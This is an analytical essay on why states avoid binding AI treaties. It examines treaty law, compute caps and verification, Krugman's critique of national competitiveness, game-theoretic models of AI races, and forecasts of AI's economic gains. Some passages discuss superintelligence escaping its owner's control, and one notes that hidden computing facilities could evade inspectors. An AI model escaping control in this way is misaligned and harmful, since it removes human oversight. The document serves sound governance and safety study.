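# Why states resist binding international AI agreements: competitiveness and strategic incentives

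## What a binding AI agreement asks of a state

International agreements on artificial intelligence are commitments between governments about how companies, laboratories and armies may develop and use AI. Governments have made many since 2023, but nearly all are voluntary. No treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A common explanation is that states fear for their competitiveness, meaning their ability to keep or gain income, industry and influence relative to other countries. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of treaty law, to see what a state gives up by joining, and of economics and game theory, to see why it might refuse a treaty that would leave it better off.

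### Signing, ratifying and declaring

A binding agreement is one that international law obliges a state to keep once it has ratified it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the basic rules and defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. States usually join a treaty in two steps. A state that signs signals that it intends to continue the process, and it must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to the obligations themselves later, when it ratifies. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the time between the two steps allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A treaty among many states commonly enters into force only after a fixed number of them have ratified it. Every party must then perform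 the treaty in good faith and may not use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

An agreement binds only the states that join it. This is a serious limitation for AI, because if the United States or China declined to join a cap on training, that country would be free to develop AI faster than the states that had accepted it.

Most declarations are not legally binding. Governments often choose the word to state an aspiration without creating an obligation, but a declaration is a treaty if the parties intended to bind themselves, as Britain and China did in their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. The wording usually shows whether they did. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, was endorsed by 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. They acknowledged a potential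 for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but used mild language for their commitments. The governments "resolve" to cooperate on identifying risks and "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure dangerous capabilities. The declaration contains no thresholds, inspections or penalties, and the governments agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

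Even a ratified treaty may not last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. They mainly provide for individual states to withdraw. For a limit on AI training, Finke recommends a four-month notice period, because the fastest construction of a frontier data-centre facility so far took about four months, and a party that saw an outsider start building would want to be free of the limit before the outsider finished.

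### The constraints on offer

Many proposals start with compute, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI systems. A few companies control the supply. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would use this concentration to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

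The same draft would restrict some research because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains, better data and algorithms would still advance capabilities if only compute were controlled. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes a treaty between the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. A state that joined would accept a restriction that could tighten after it signed.

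A requirement to test models before release would be less demanding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the usual proposal in the international debate on "red lines" is to make developers show that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability before it reaches the market. Other proposals would forbid a particular use of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a New York forum in September 2026 at which ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. A ban on such weapons would affect armed forces and arms makers but not most of the civilian AI industry.

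Verifying compliance with any of these rules places a further demand on the state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three tasks for inspectors: locating compute, confirming that known compute is not running a large training job, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Four would require an authority's approval before a training run begins, and only two would cap chip production. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not commercial secrecy or sovereignty, which are likely to be a government's first objections.

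Very little binding international regulation of AI exists. At Seoul in 2024, 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement and 16 AI developers made voluntary safety commitments (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026), but neither Bletchley nor Seoul produced a binding agreement to pause risky development (Csernatoni, *The AI Governance Arms Race*, 2024). The one European treaty, a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, has 21 signatories, but only the EU has ratified it, and the Dutch government's treaty record gives no date of entry into force (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to found an AI organisation based in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). International schemes to govern compute are still at the conceptual or early negotiation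 stage (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Nothing in force limits frontier development worldwide, and in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a framework for AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

### Do countries compete?

Competitiveness is a business term, and the economist Paul Krugman thought it a bad one for nations. He argued in *Competitiveness* (1994) that an uncompetitive firm eventually closes, whereas countries do not go out of business. Coke and Pepsi are close to pure rivals, because Pepsi's workers buy hardly any of the Coke sold. The big industrial countries are each other's main customers and suppliers, so growth in one tends, if anything, to help the rest.

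Krugman also tested whether international competition drives living standards. If it does, a country's purchasing power should at some point grow noticeably more slowly than its output, because the country has to sell its exports ever more cheaply. In the United States between 1959 and 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85% a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87%. Between 1973 and 1990, the figures were 0.73% and 0.65%. Slower productivity growth at home therefore explained 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power, and the results were similar for Europe and Japan.

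ITIF (2011), a think tank that works on innovation policy, called Krugman's view "flat wrong" and pointed to lost manufacturing jobs, high unemployment and a last-place ranking among 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation. Those figures do not separate the effects of foreign competition from those of domestic problems, so they do not refute his arithmetic. *The ‘dangerous obsession’ with cost competitiveness* offers a better reply, arguing that policy-makers never understood "competitiveness" in quite the way he assumed.

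Krugman's argument, applied to AI, is a problem for the view that competitiveness explains the lack of a binding treaty. If living standards follow domestic productivity, a country that restricts its own AI loses roughly the same income whether or not its rivals accept the restriction. A government that cared only about living standards would then have little reason to insist that others sign too. That could change if the country paid more and more for imported AI services while its exports fetched less, because its purchasing power would fall behind. Krugman's data end in 1990 and cannot rule this out. Governments may also care about more than living standards, and Krugman himself grants that "there is always a rivalry for status and power".

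### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain is what it gets for itself, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with its rivals. The two can lead to opposite decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without an agreement, the state ahead in AI (the leader) would have an income of 120 and the state next behind it (the follower) would have 90, after both have paid for accidents with unsafe systems. An agreement that prevents the accidents and shares some technology would raise their incomes to 126 and 108. Both gain, the leader by 6 and the follower by 18, but the leader's advantage shrinks from 30 to 18.

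Now suppose each state values its own income plus *w* times its advantage over the other, where *w* expresses how much it cares about the gap. The leader values the outcome without an agreement at 120 + 30*w* and the outcome with one at 126 + 18*w*. It signs only if 6 is greater than 12*w*, which means *w* must be below one half. The follower signs whatever its *w*, since its income rises and the gap narrows. A leader with *w* above one half turns down 6 units of income, which is consistent with its preferences.

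### Two games

In that example, a treaty fails because one side does not want it, but treaties can also fail when both sides want them. Two of the simplest games in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, model this situation. In each, two states choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state would gain by changing only its own.

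Table 1. Prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff first, then B's)

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 (equilibrium) |

If state B restrains itself, state A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Promises don't change this, because a state that believes the other's promise still does better by breaking its own.

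A penalty for breaking the agreement would help. Racing against a partner that keeps the agreement earns 2 more than keeping it, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2. If inspectors would catch only half of all breaches, the actual penalty has to exceed 4. The prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement in this sense, and great powers are least likely to face it. Finke expects that unless they have some technical means of halting each other's AI development, only minor material consequences would hold them to a treaty, and reputation would be their main reason to comply.

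Table 2 changes only the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because a state that rushes ahead is likely to build something it cannot control.

Table 2. Trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt (A's payoff first, then B's)

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 (equilibrium) | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 (equilibrium) |

If B restrains itself, A now does best by restraining itself as well, 3 against 2. If B races, A still does better to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A holds back if *p* is above one half. A needs assurance that B is keeping its side, but no penalty is necessary. Inspection can supply that assurance,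 though Koopmanschap and Barten judge that finding hidden computing facilities becomes intractable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

Concern for relative gains can turn the second game into the first. With the same *w* applied to Table 2, racing alone is worth 2 + 2*w*, which exceeds the 3 from joint restraint when *w* is greater than one half. Mutual racing is then the only equilibrium, even if only one state has a *w* that high, because the other does better to race too when it knows its rival will. Governments that disagree about whether an AI treaty could work may therefore agree about the dangers but differ over how much coming first is worth. Models with AI-specific payoffs are attempts to determine this value.

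### Where the costs fall

An agreement can harm a state by lowering its output, affecting jobs, or weakening its position against rivals. A limit on AI lowers output by holding back the productivity gains that AI would have brought. Finke says these forgone benefits are why most proposed limits are meant to end eventually.

A limit may reduce investment and hiring in the AI industry, but it may also protect workers whom AI would replace, and Finke lists rising unemployment among the harms that governments might sign a treaty to reduce. Claims about jobs also need a check on the size of the effect. Krugman examined a claim that trade deficits had pushed a million Americans out of manufacturing jobs paying 30% more than services, and that this explained a 6% fall in real wages. Those numbers imply that the average wage fell by less than 0.3%.

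A state's position against its rivals under an agreement depends on who else joins and who is ahead at the time. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and expects the incentives to join to depend on that gap. A cap on training compute would formally bind both countries equally, but algorithms would keep improving, and the country behind could catch up by improving its algorithms faster. The leader may therefore have more to lose from the agreement.

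## Models of two states racing to build advanced AI

The payoffs in the two games above are arbitrary numbers. Since 2013, several groups of researchers have tried to derive them from features of AI development, such as the distance between the rivals, the speed a state gains by neglecting safety, and the damage an accident would do. Their models differ on whether two self-interested states would keep to a pause, mostly because of a few assumptions.

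### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones extend. Its players are development teams, but they could equally be states. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race to build the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk of a disaster that harms every team equally.

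Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, matters because safety can set a team back by at most one point. One point seldom decides a race when capabilities range up to 10, but it often does when they range only up to 1.

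When two teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, a team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Each win it takes from its rival is worth *e* times its safety level, but it also runs the extra risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when safety equals μ/(2*e*). If μ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%.

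The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also cover teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's.

Table 3. Chance of disaster with two teams

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, but knowing both can lower or raise the risk compared with knowing only one's own. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the follower is close behind. When they are private, a team takes risks only if its own capability is low, and it can then win only if its rival's is low too, which becomes rare as μ rises. Treaty inspections could therefore affect the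 risk by giving each state information about the other's capability. If an agreement collapsed after inspections had shown two hostile states that they were nearly equal, the race that followed could be more dangerous than if there had been no inspections.

### When small leads decide the race

In that model the best score always wins. Research involves luck, however, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it through a quantity they call decisiveness, *m*. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

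exp(*m* *k*₁) / [exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂)]

where exp(*x*) is the constant 2.718 raised to the power *x*. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of races when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and more than 99% when it is 50.

Luck makes states more careful, since a lead gained by giving up safety may not win the race. It also changes the finding about information. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, public information becomes the riskier condition when *m* is above 6. They also found that when the loser tests dangerous technology too, the race is more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters.

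The historical cases fit the model unevenly. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing their results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States made its research secret and gave it a huge budget. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was closer than Washington had thought, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. Both cases are plausible examples of the mechanism. The missile build-up of the late 1950s is a weaker example. The United States overestimated the Soviet arsenal and had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4 by 1961, but the danger was war, whereas the model concerns accidents in developing a new technology.

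*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on speed and openness. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a fast and transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks fast competition is itself the danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. The result on decisiveness suggests that transparency is a safeguard if a small lead decides little, but that Brundage's worry is better founded if a lead of a few months could decide everything.

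### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Both of those models assume a race and examine how careful the racers will be. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines whether states would race at all. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff *A*, while the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If at least one country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

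Accelerating alone improves a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c*, and a trust dilemma if *c* is larger.

As a hypothetical example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 40 and *x* be 0.3. Mutual restraint is then worth 70 to each country, and accelerating alone adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 before any losses. If acceleration by either country or both causes each a loss of 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 72 and leaves its rival with 48. Both therefore accelerate and get 60. If the loss is 15, accelerating alone yields only 67, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

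In this model, a country never gains by holding back while its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues define the cost, *c*, so that the rival's acceleration alone triggers all of it. A country that holds back therefore gives up the prize without reducing the cost.

They then let the game run over many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries meanwhile earn an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off and restraint earns a higher interim return than racing. The second condition is doubtful, because a country that develops AI faster would normally expect to sell more of it. In that case, distant timelines make restraint harder to sustain, because there are more rounds in which to earn the extra income.

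Table 4 continues the example with a one-in-ten chance of AGI per round, which leaves nine rounds of interim income on average. In the lower row, each country holds back until the other accelerates and then accelerates permanently.

Table 4. Shared cost *c* above which mutual restraint is stable

| | Both paces earn the same in the interim | Accelerating earns 1 more per round |
|---|---|---|
| Countries choose once and never revise | 12 | 21 |
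| Each accelerates permanently once the other does | 1.2 | 10.2 |

When states can respond to cheating, the required cost falls from 12 to 1.2, because a state that cheats keeps its head start for only one round. The threat of a response works only if the other side notices the breach, which is why monitoring takes up so much of the debate about a pause. Adding one unit of interim income per round removes most of the benefit of being able to respond, even though the prize is 100. Competitiveness in the everyday sense, meaning next year's income from selling and using AI, can therefore defeat an agreement that fear of the final outcome would have supported.

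### The cost at which a pause pays

The most detailed case for a pause is by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They model a leader and a follower that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Five quantities determine the result:

- The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage in compute, research and the like. It is 0 at parity and has no upper limit.
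- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*.
- The cost of lost control *C* is the damage from an uncontrolled system, measured against the value of a safe win. At a *C* of 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty σ measures how far chance can override the capability gap.
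- The safety level *s* is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a winner that raced has a 15% risk of catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/[1 + exp(−Δ/σ)]. This is the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues with σ equal to 1/*m*. A state that races against a pausing rival gains as much as if its capability had risen by 1 − *s*, or 0.15. Writing *s*₁ for a state's own safety and *s*₂ for its rival's, its expected payoff is

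(chance of winning) × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*]

*C* can take any size, which is the important change from Armstrong and colleagues' model. In that model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which corresponds to a *C* of 0 here.

Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing gives each state two thresholds. Let *b* be (1 − *s*)/σ, the speed advantage of racing adjusted for luck, and let *L* be the chance that the state loses if both choose alike. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

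*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*b*)] × *L* − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*b*) − 1] × *L* − 1

At parity, *L* is one half for both states. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, *b* is 1.5. The first threshold is then 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59, and the second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or 8.86. When *C* is at the first threshold, a state whose rival pauses does equally well by pausing or racing. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82%, but a risky win is worth only 0.61, so its expected payoff is also 0.5.

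Table 5. Cost of lost control *C* above which a state pauses (*s* = 0.85)

| | If its rival pauses | Even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Parity, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Parity, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader by 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | any cost | 1.35 |
| Follower by 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race and no other outcome is stable. If the states are at parity and *W* is 1, this happens whenever *C* is below 1.59. Trust is the trust dilemma, and it occurs when *C* is between 1.59 and 8.86. In Safe Harmony, where *C* is higher still, both states pause without needing assurance.

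The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *C* is 2. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, because *C* is above both of its thresholds, and the follower races whatever the leader does, because *C* is below both of its own. Racing while the leader pauses raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% of that 38%, or nearly 6%. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models the deployment of risky technologies, reaches a related result, in which a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up, while one that is close behind and very hostile gambles.

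Both states could gain from a bargain in which the follower pauses. Pausing would lower the follower's expected payoff from 0.21 to 0.12 but raise the leader's from 0.51 to 0.88, so the leader could compensate the follower for the lost 0.09 and still be much better off. *The IAEA Solution* analyses an exchange of this kind, in which a follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that cares strongly about relative gains might still refuse.

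The formulas also imply that Trust disappears once the gap is large enough. With a 15% risk and σ at 0.1, it exists only for gaps below about 0.13, whatever the value of *W*. At that gap, the leader would win 79% of races in which both sides made the same choice. A model of two equal states therefore overstates how common the trust dilemma would be between a clear leader and a clear follower.

### Which game is it?

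In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that states face a trust dilemma, but they use a different argument. They accept two premises held by those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to overpower a nuclear-armed state could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and gaining such an advantage suddenly would probably require very rapid progress, which is when control is hardest. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end American democracy.

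These dangers make joint restraint the best outcome for each state, but the paper's payoff table does not quite show a trust dilemma. It gives 2 to a state that cooperates with a defector and 0 to the defector, which makes cooperation the best choice whatever the rival does. Swapping those two numbers produces the game that Katzke and Futerman describe in words. Mutual restraint is then worth 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0, and a state holds back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect. However, the one-in-nine threshold depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10, and a smaller benefit would require more confidence in the rival's restraint.

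Another of their examples shows how easily that confidence could fail. The United States thinks it has a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States abstains, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. The example assumes that the United States would be abstaining without a treaty, whose purpose would be to lower the 20% chance.

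*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, makes the argument with fewer assumptions about military affairs. In its model, both states get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If one wins the race, it gets *V* and its rival gets −*V*, unless the winner loses control and causes a catastrophe, in which case both get −*D*. A state that is sure its rival will hold back will also hold back if the probability of catastrophe exceeds *V*/(*V* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the post's title overstates its result.

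The post is a reply to two writers who consider an agreement hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments alarmed enough to negotiate over safety would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake, and that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart here because a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence means using it. A state that abstained therefore could not retaliate against a secret builder. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". Under the formula, that is true only if catastrophe is no worse than losing. The formula does not remove the worry about a secret builder, and the post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

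*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a more pessimistic game, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other in equilibrium. Adding "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, allowing preemptive strikes, and repeating the game each make the rivalry worse. In the other RAND model, repetition supports restraint if breaches are visible. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after including existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

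These papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly about how large the shared danger is compared with the prize. In each model, racing is the only sensible choice until that danger is high enough, at which point holding back is sensible too. For the same reason, Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to calling the situation an arms race. The term presupposes that going fast is good for whoever does it, and it may not be, even on selfish grounds.

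The models differ on whether a state should ever pause alone. In the blog post and in the model of Abraham and colleagues, one racing state creates as much danger as two, so pausing while a rival races is pointless. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing alone can be worthwhile, because the state that pauses may still win the race and would do so safely.

### What the thresholds depend on

When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still obtains superintelligence, without risk, and collects the winner's payoff, so the term describes slow and careful development. Under an agreed halt, nobody would win, and a state that broke it would be racing against no one. The blog post's assumptions fit a halt better. With a 15% risk and the same scale for *C*, they put the threshold for a stable mutual pause at 2.33 instead of 1.59. The threshold would also rise, to about 2.0 at parity, if careful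 development carried a 5% risk of its own.

The 15% risk from racing is an assumption based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of around 5% for human extinction and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. They also cite an older survey in which the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad result was 31%. None of these figures measures how much more dangerous a race would be than a pause, which is the quantity in the model.

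The 15% risk from racing also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so changing the risk changes the speed too. At parity, raising the risk from 5% to 30% lowers the threshold for a joint pause from 2.93 to 0.58, which makes the pause easier to keep. It also raises the threshold for pausing against a racer from 5.16 to 21.27, which makes pausing much harder to justify, because the model assumes that a state taking more risk is much faster. Nothing about AI requires this link between risk and speed. If a state could race as fast as in the original example at only a 5% risk, the threshold for a joint pause would be 6.77 rather than 2.93.

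A single-move model leaves out responses to cheating, which cut the required cost by a factor of ten in the upper-left and lower-left cells of Table 4. It also leaves out timing. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a game with many moves, a state would pause until it had less to gain from further safety work than from getting ahead of its rival. An agreement might then hold for some years and break down just as the decisive systems came within reach.

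Treating each state as one player leaves out the companies and politicians who make the decisions. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their countries' AI developers. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest. Both models also include only two countries. A third country able to race would give the other two another reason to doubt that a pause would last.

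In the models, both sides know the payoffs, but real governments act on beliefs. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, which suggests a winner's advantage well below 1. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a mistaken fear of such a strike could still provoke an attack. The two governments may also hold different beliefs. At parity with *W* at 1, a state that estimates *C* at 2 would join a pause. If its rival estimates *C* at 1, the rival races regardless, and the first state then races too.

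Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They point to the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, to polls in which 43% of respondents worried about extinction and 61% saw risks to humanity, and to the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. This is evidence of concern among researchers and the public, and of some concern in governments, but it does not show that any government thinks the danger exceeds the prize. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely. Their affiliation is a reason to look closely at the choice of inputs and at the claim that a stable pause is becoming more likely, though it does not affect the algebra, which anyone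 can check. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that the room for a stable pause currently appears limited.

Their evidence also covers only half of the comparison. *C* is a ratio, so it falls when a government expects more from winning, even if its fear of an accident is unchanged. Abraham and colleagues cite forecasts that AI will bring worldwide economic gains of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, and a July 2025 White House plan that stresses national leadership in AI. If a state with a *C* of 2 doubles its estimate of the prize, its *C* falls to 1. At parity with a winner-takes-all prize, that drop is enough to make a government race when it would otherwise have joined a pause.

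## How much income AI is expected to add, and to which countries

Economists' estimates of how much AI is worth differ by far more than a factor of two, which could be enough to make a government race instead of pause. In a well-known low forecast, AI raises American output by about 1% over ten years. In one model where AI takes over research, the economy of 2045 is on average more than three times as large as it would be if AI only assisted people.

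### From tasks to national income

The low forecast comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises national productivity in proportion to that part's share of output. He then needs only the share of tasks that AI will affect and the average saving on each. From these he estimates the change in total factor productivity (TFP), the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital.

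Acemoglu explained the inputs in an interview with Nathan (2024), in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs publication:

- AI could in principle transform 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value.
- Firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years.
- AI cuts the labour cost of an affected task by 27%, the average from two studies.

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that by 27% gives 1.24%, almost twice the published result of 0.66%. The published result is lower because the 27% saving applies only to labour, and tasks also use equipment and buildings. It implies that labour makes up about 53% of the cost of the affected tasks.

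Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53%, because some tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the studies. The effect on GDP is larger, at 0.9%, because firms would invest more in response. Over the decade, that adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth.

The 23% is the weakest input, because Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision and applied it to all AI. The calculation also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, because he expected few if any to arrive within ten years. It predates the spread of AI agents, which carry out work with little supervision. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) reports that almost a quarter of the AI-using firms in a 2026 Deloitte survey used agents at least moderately.

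### Where Goldman Sachs's 7% comes from

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs reached a much higher figure in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They used a database of more than 900 American occupations and assumed that AI could do 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty (for example, working out the interest cost of financing a building). On that basis, they estimated that AI could automate a quarter of work in the United States and 18% worldwide. They assumed that 7% of American workers would lose their jobs to AI and that most of them would find slightly less productive ones. They also assumed that many other workers' productivity would grow at the rate seen in firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI.

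Hatzius and colleagues estimate that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, starting once about half of businesses have adopted it. They also estimate that it would eventually raise annual world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. The 7% is a one-time rise in the level of output, and it is hard to reproduce from their other figures. They put the extra productivity growth across the countries they cover at 1.4 points a year, which would compound to about 15% over a decade.

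The estimates also varied widely with the difficulty of the tasks AI could handle. If AI could handle only level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for the main point, the American gain would fall to 0.3 points a year. At level 6, which includes analysing the cost of medical care in all US hospitals, it would rise to 2.9. Models in late 2026 do much harder tasks than those included in the baseline, so its limit on difficulty now looks too low. Its assumptions about adoption remain untested.

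Joseph Briggs later compared the two forecasts in the same publication as Acemoglu's interview.

Table 6. From Acemoglu's forecast to Goldman Sachs's (rise in US total factor productivity over ten years)

| Step | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.5 |
| AI can do slightly more tasks | +0.3 |
| Firms automate all of those tasks, including ones not yet worth automating | +4.3 |
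| Larger savings per task | +0.9 |
| Workers who keep their jobs produce more | +0.8 |
| Displaced workers move to new jobs, and new tasks appear | +2.4 |
| Goldman Sachs's estimate | 9.2 |

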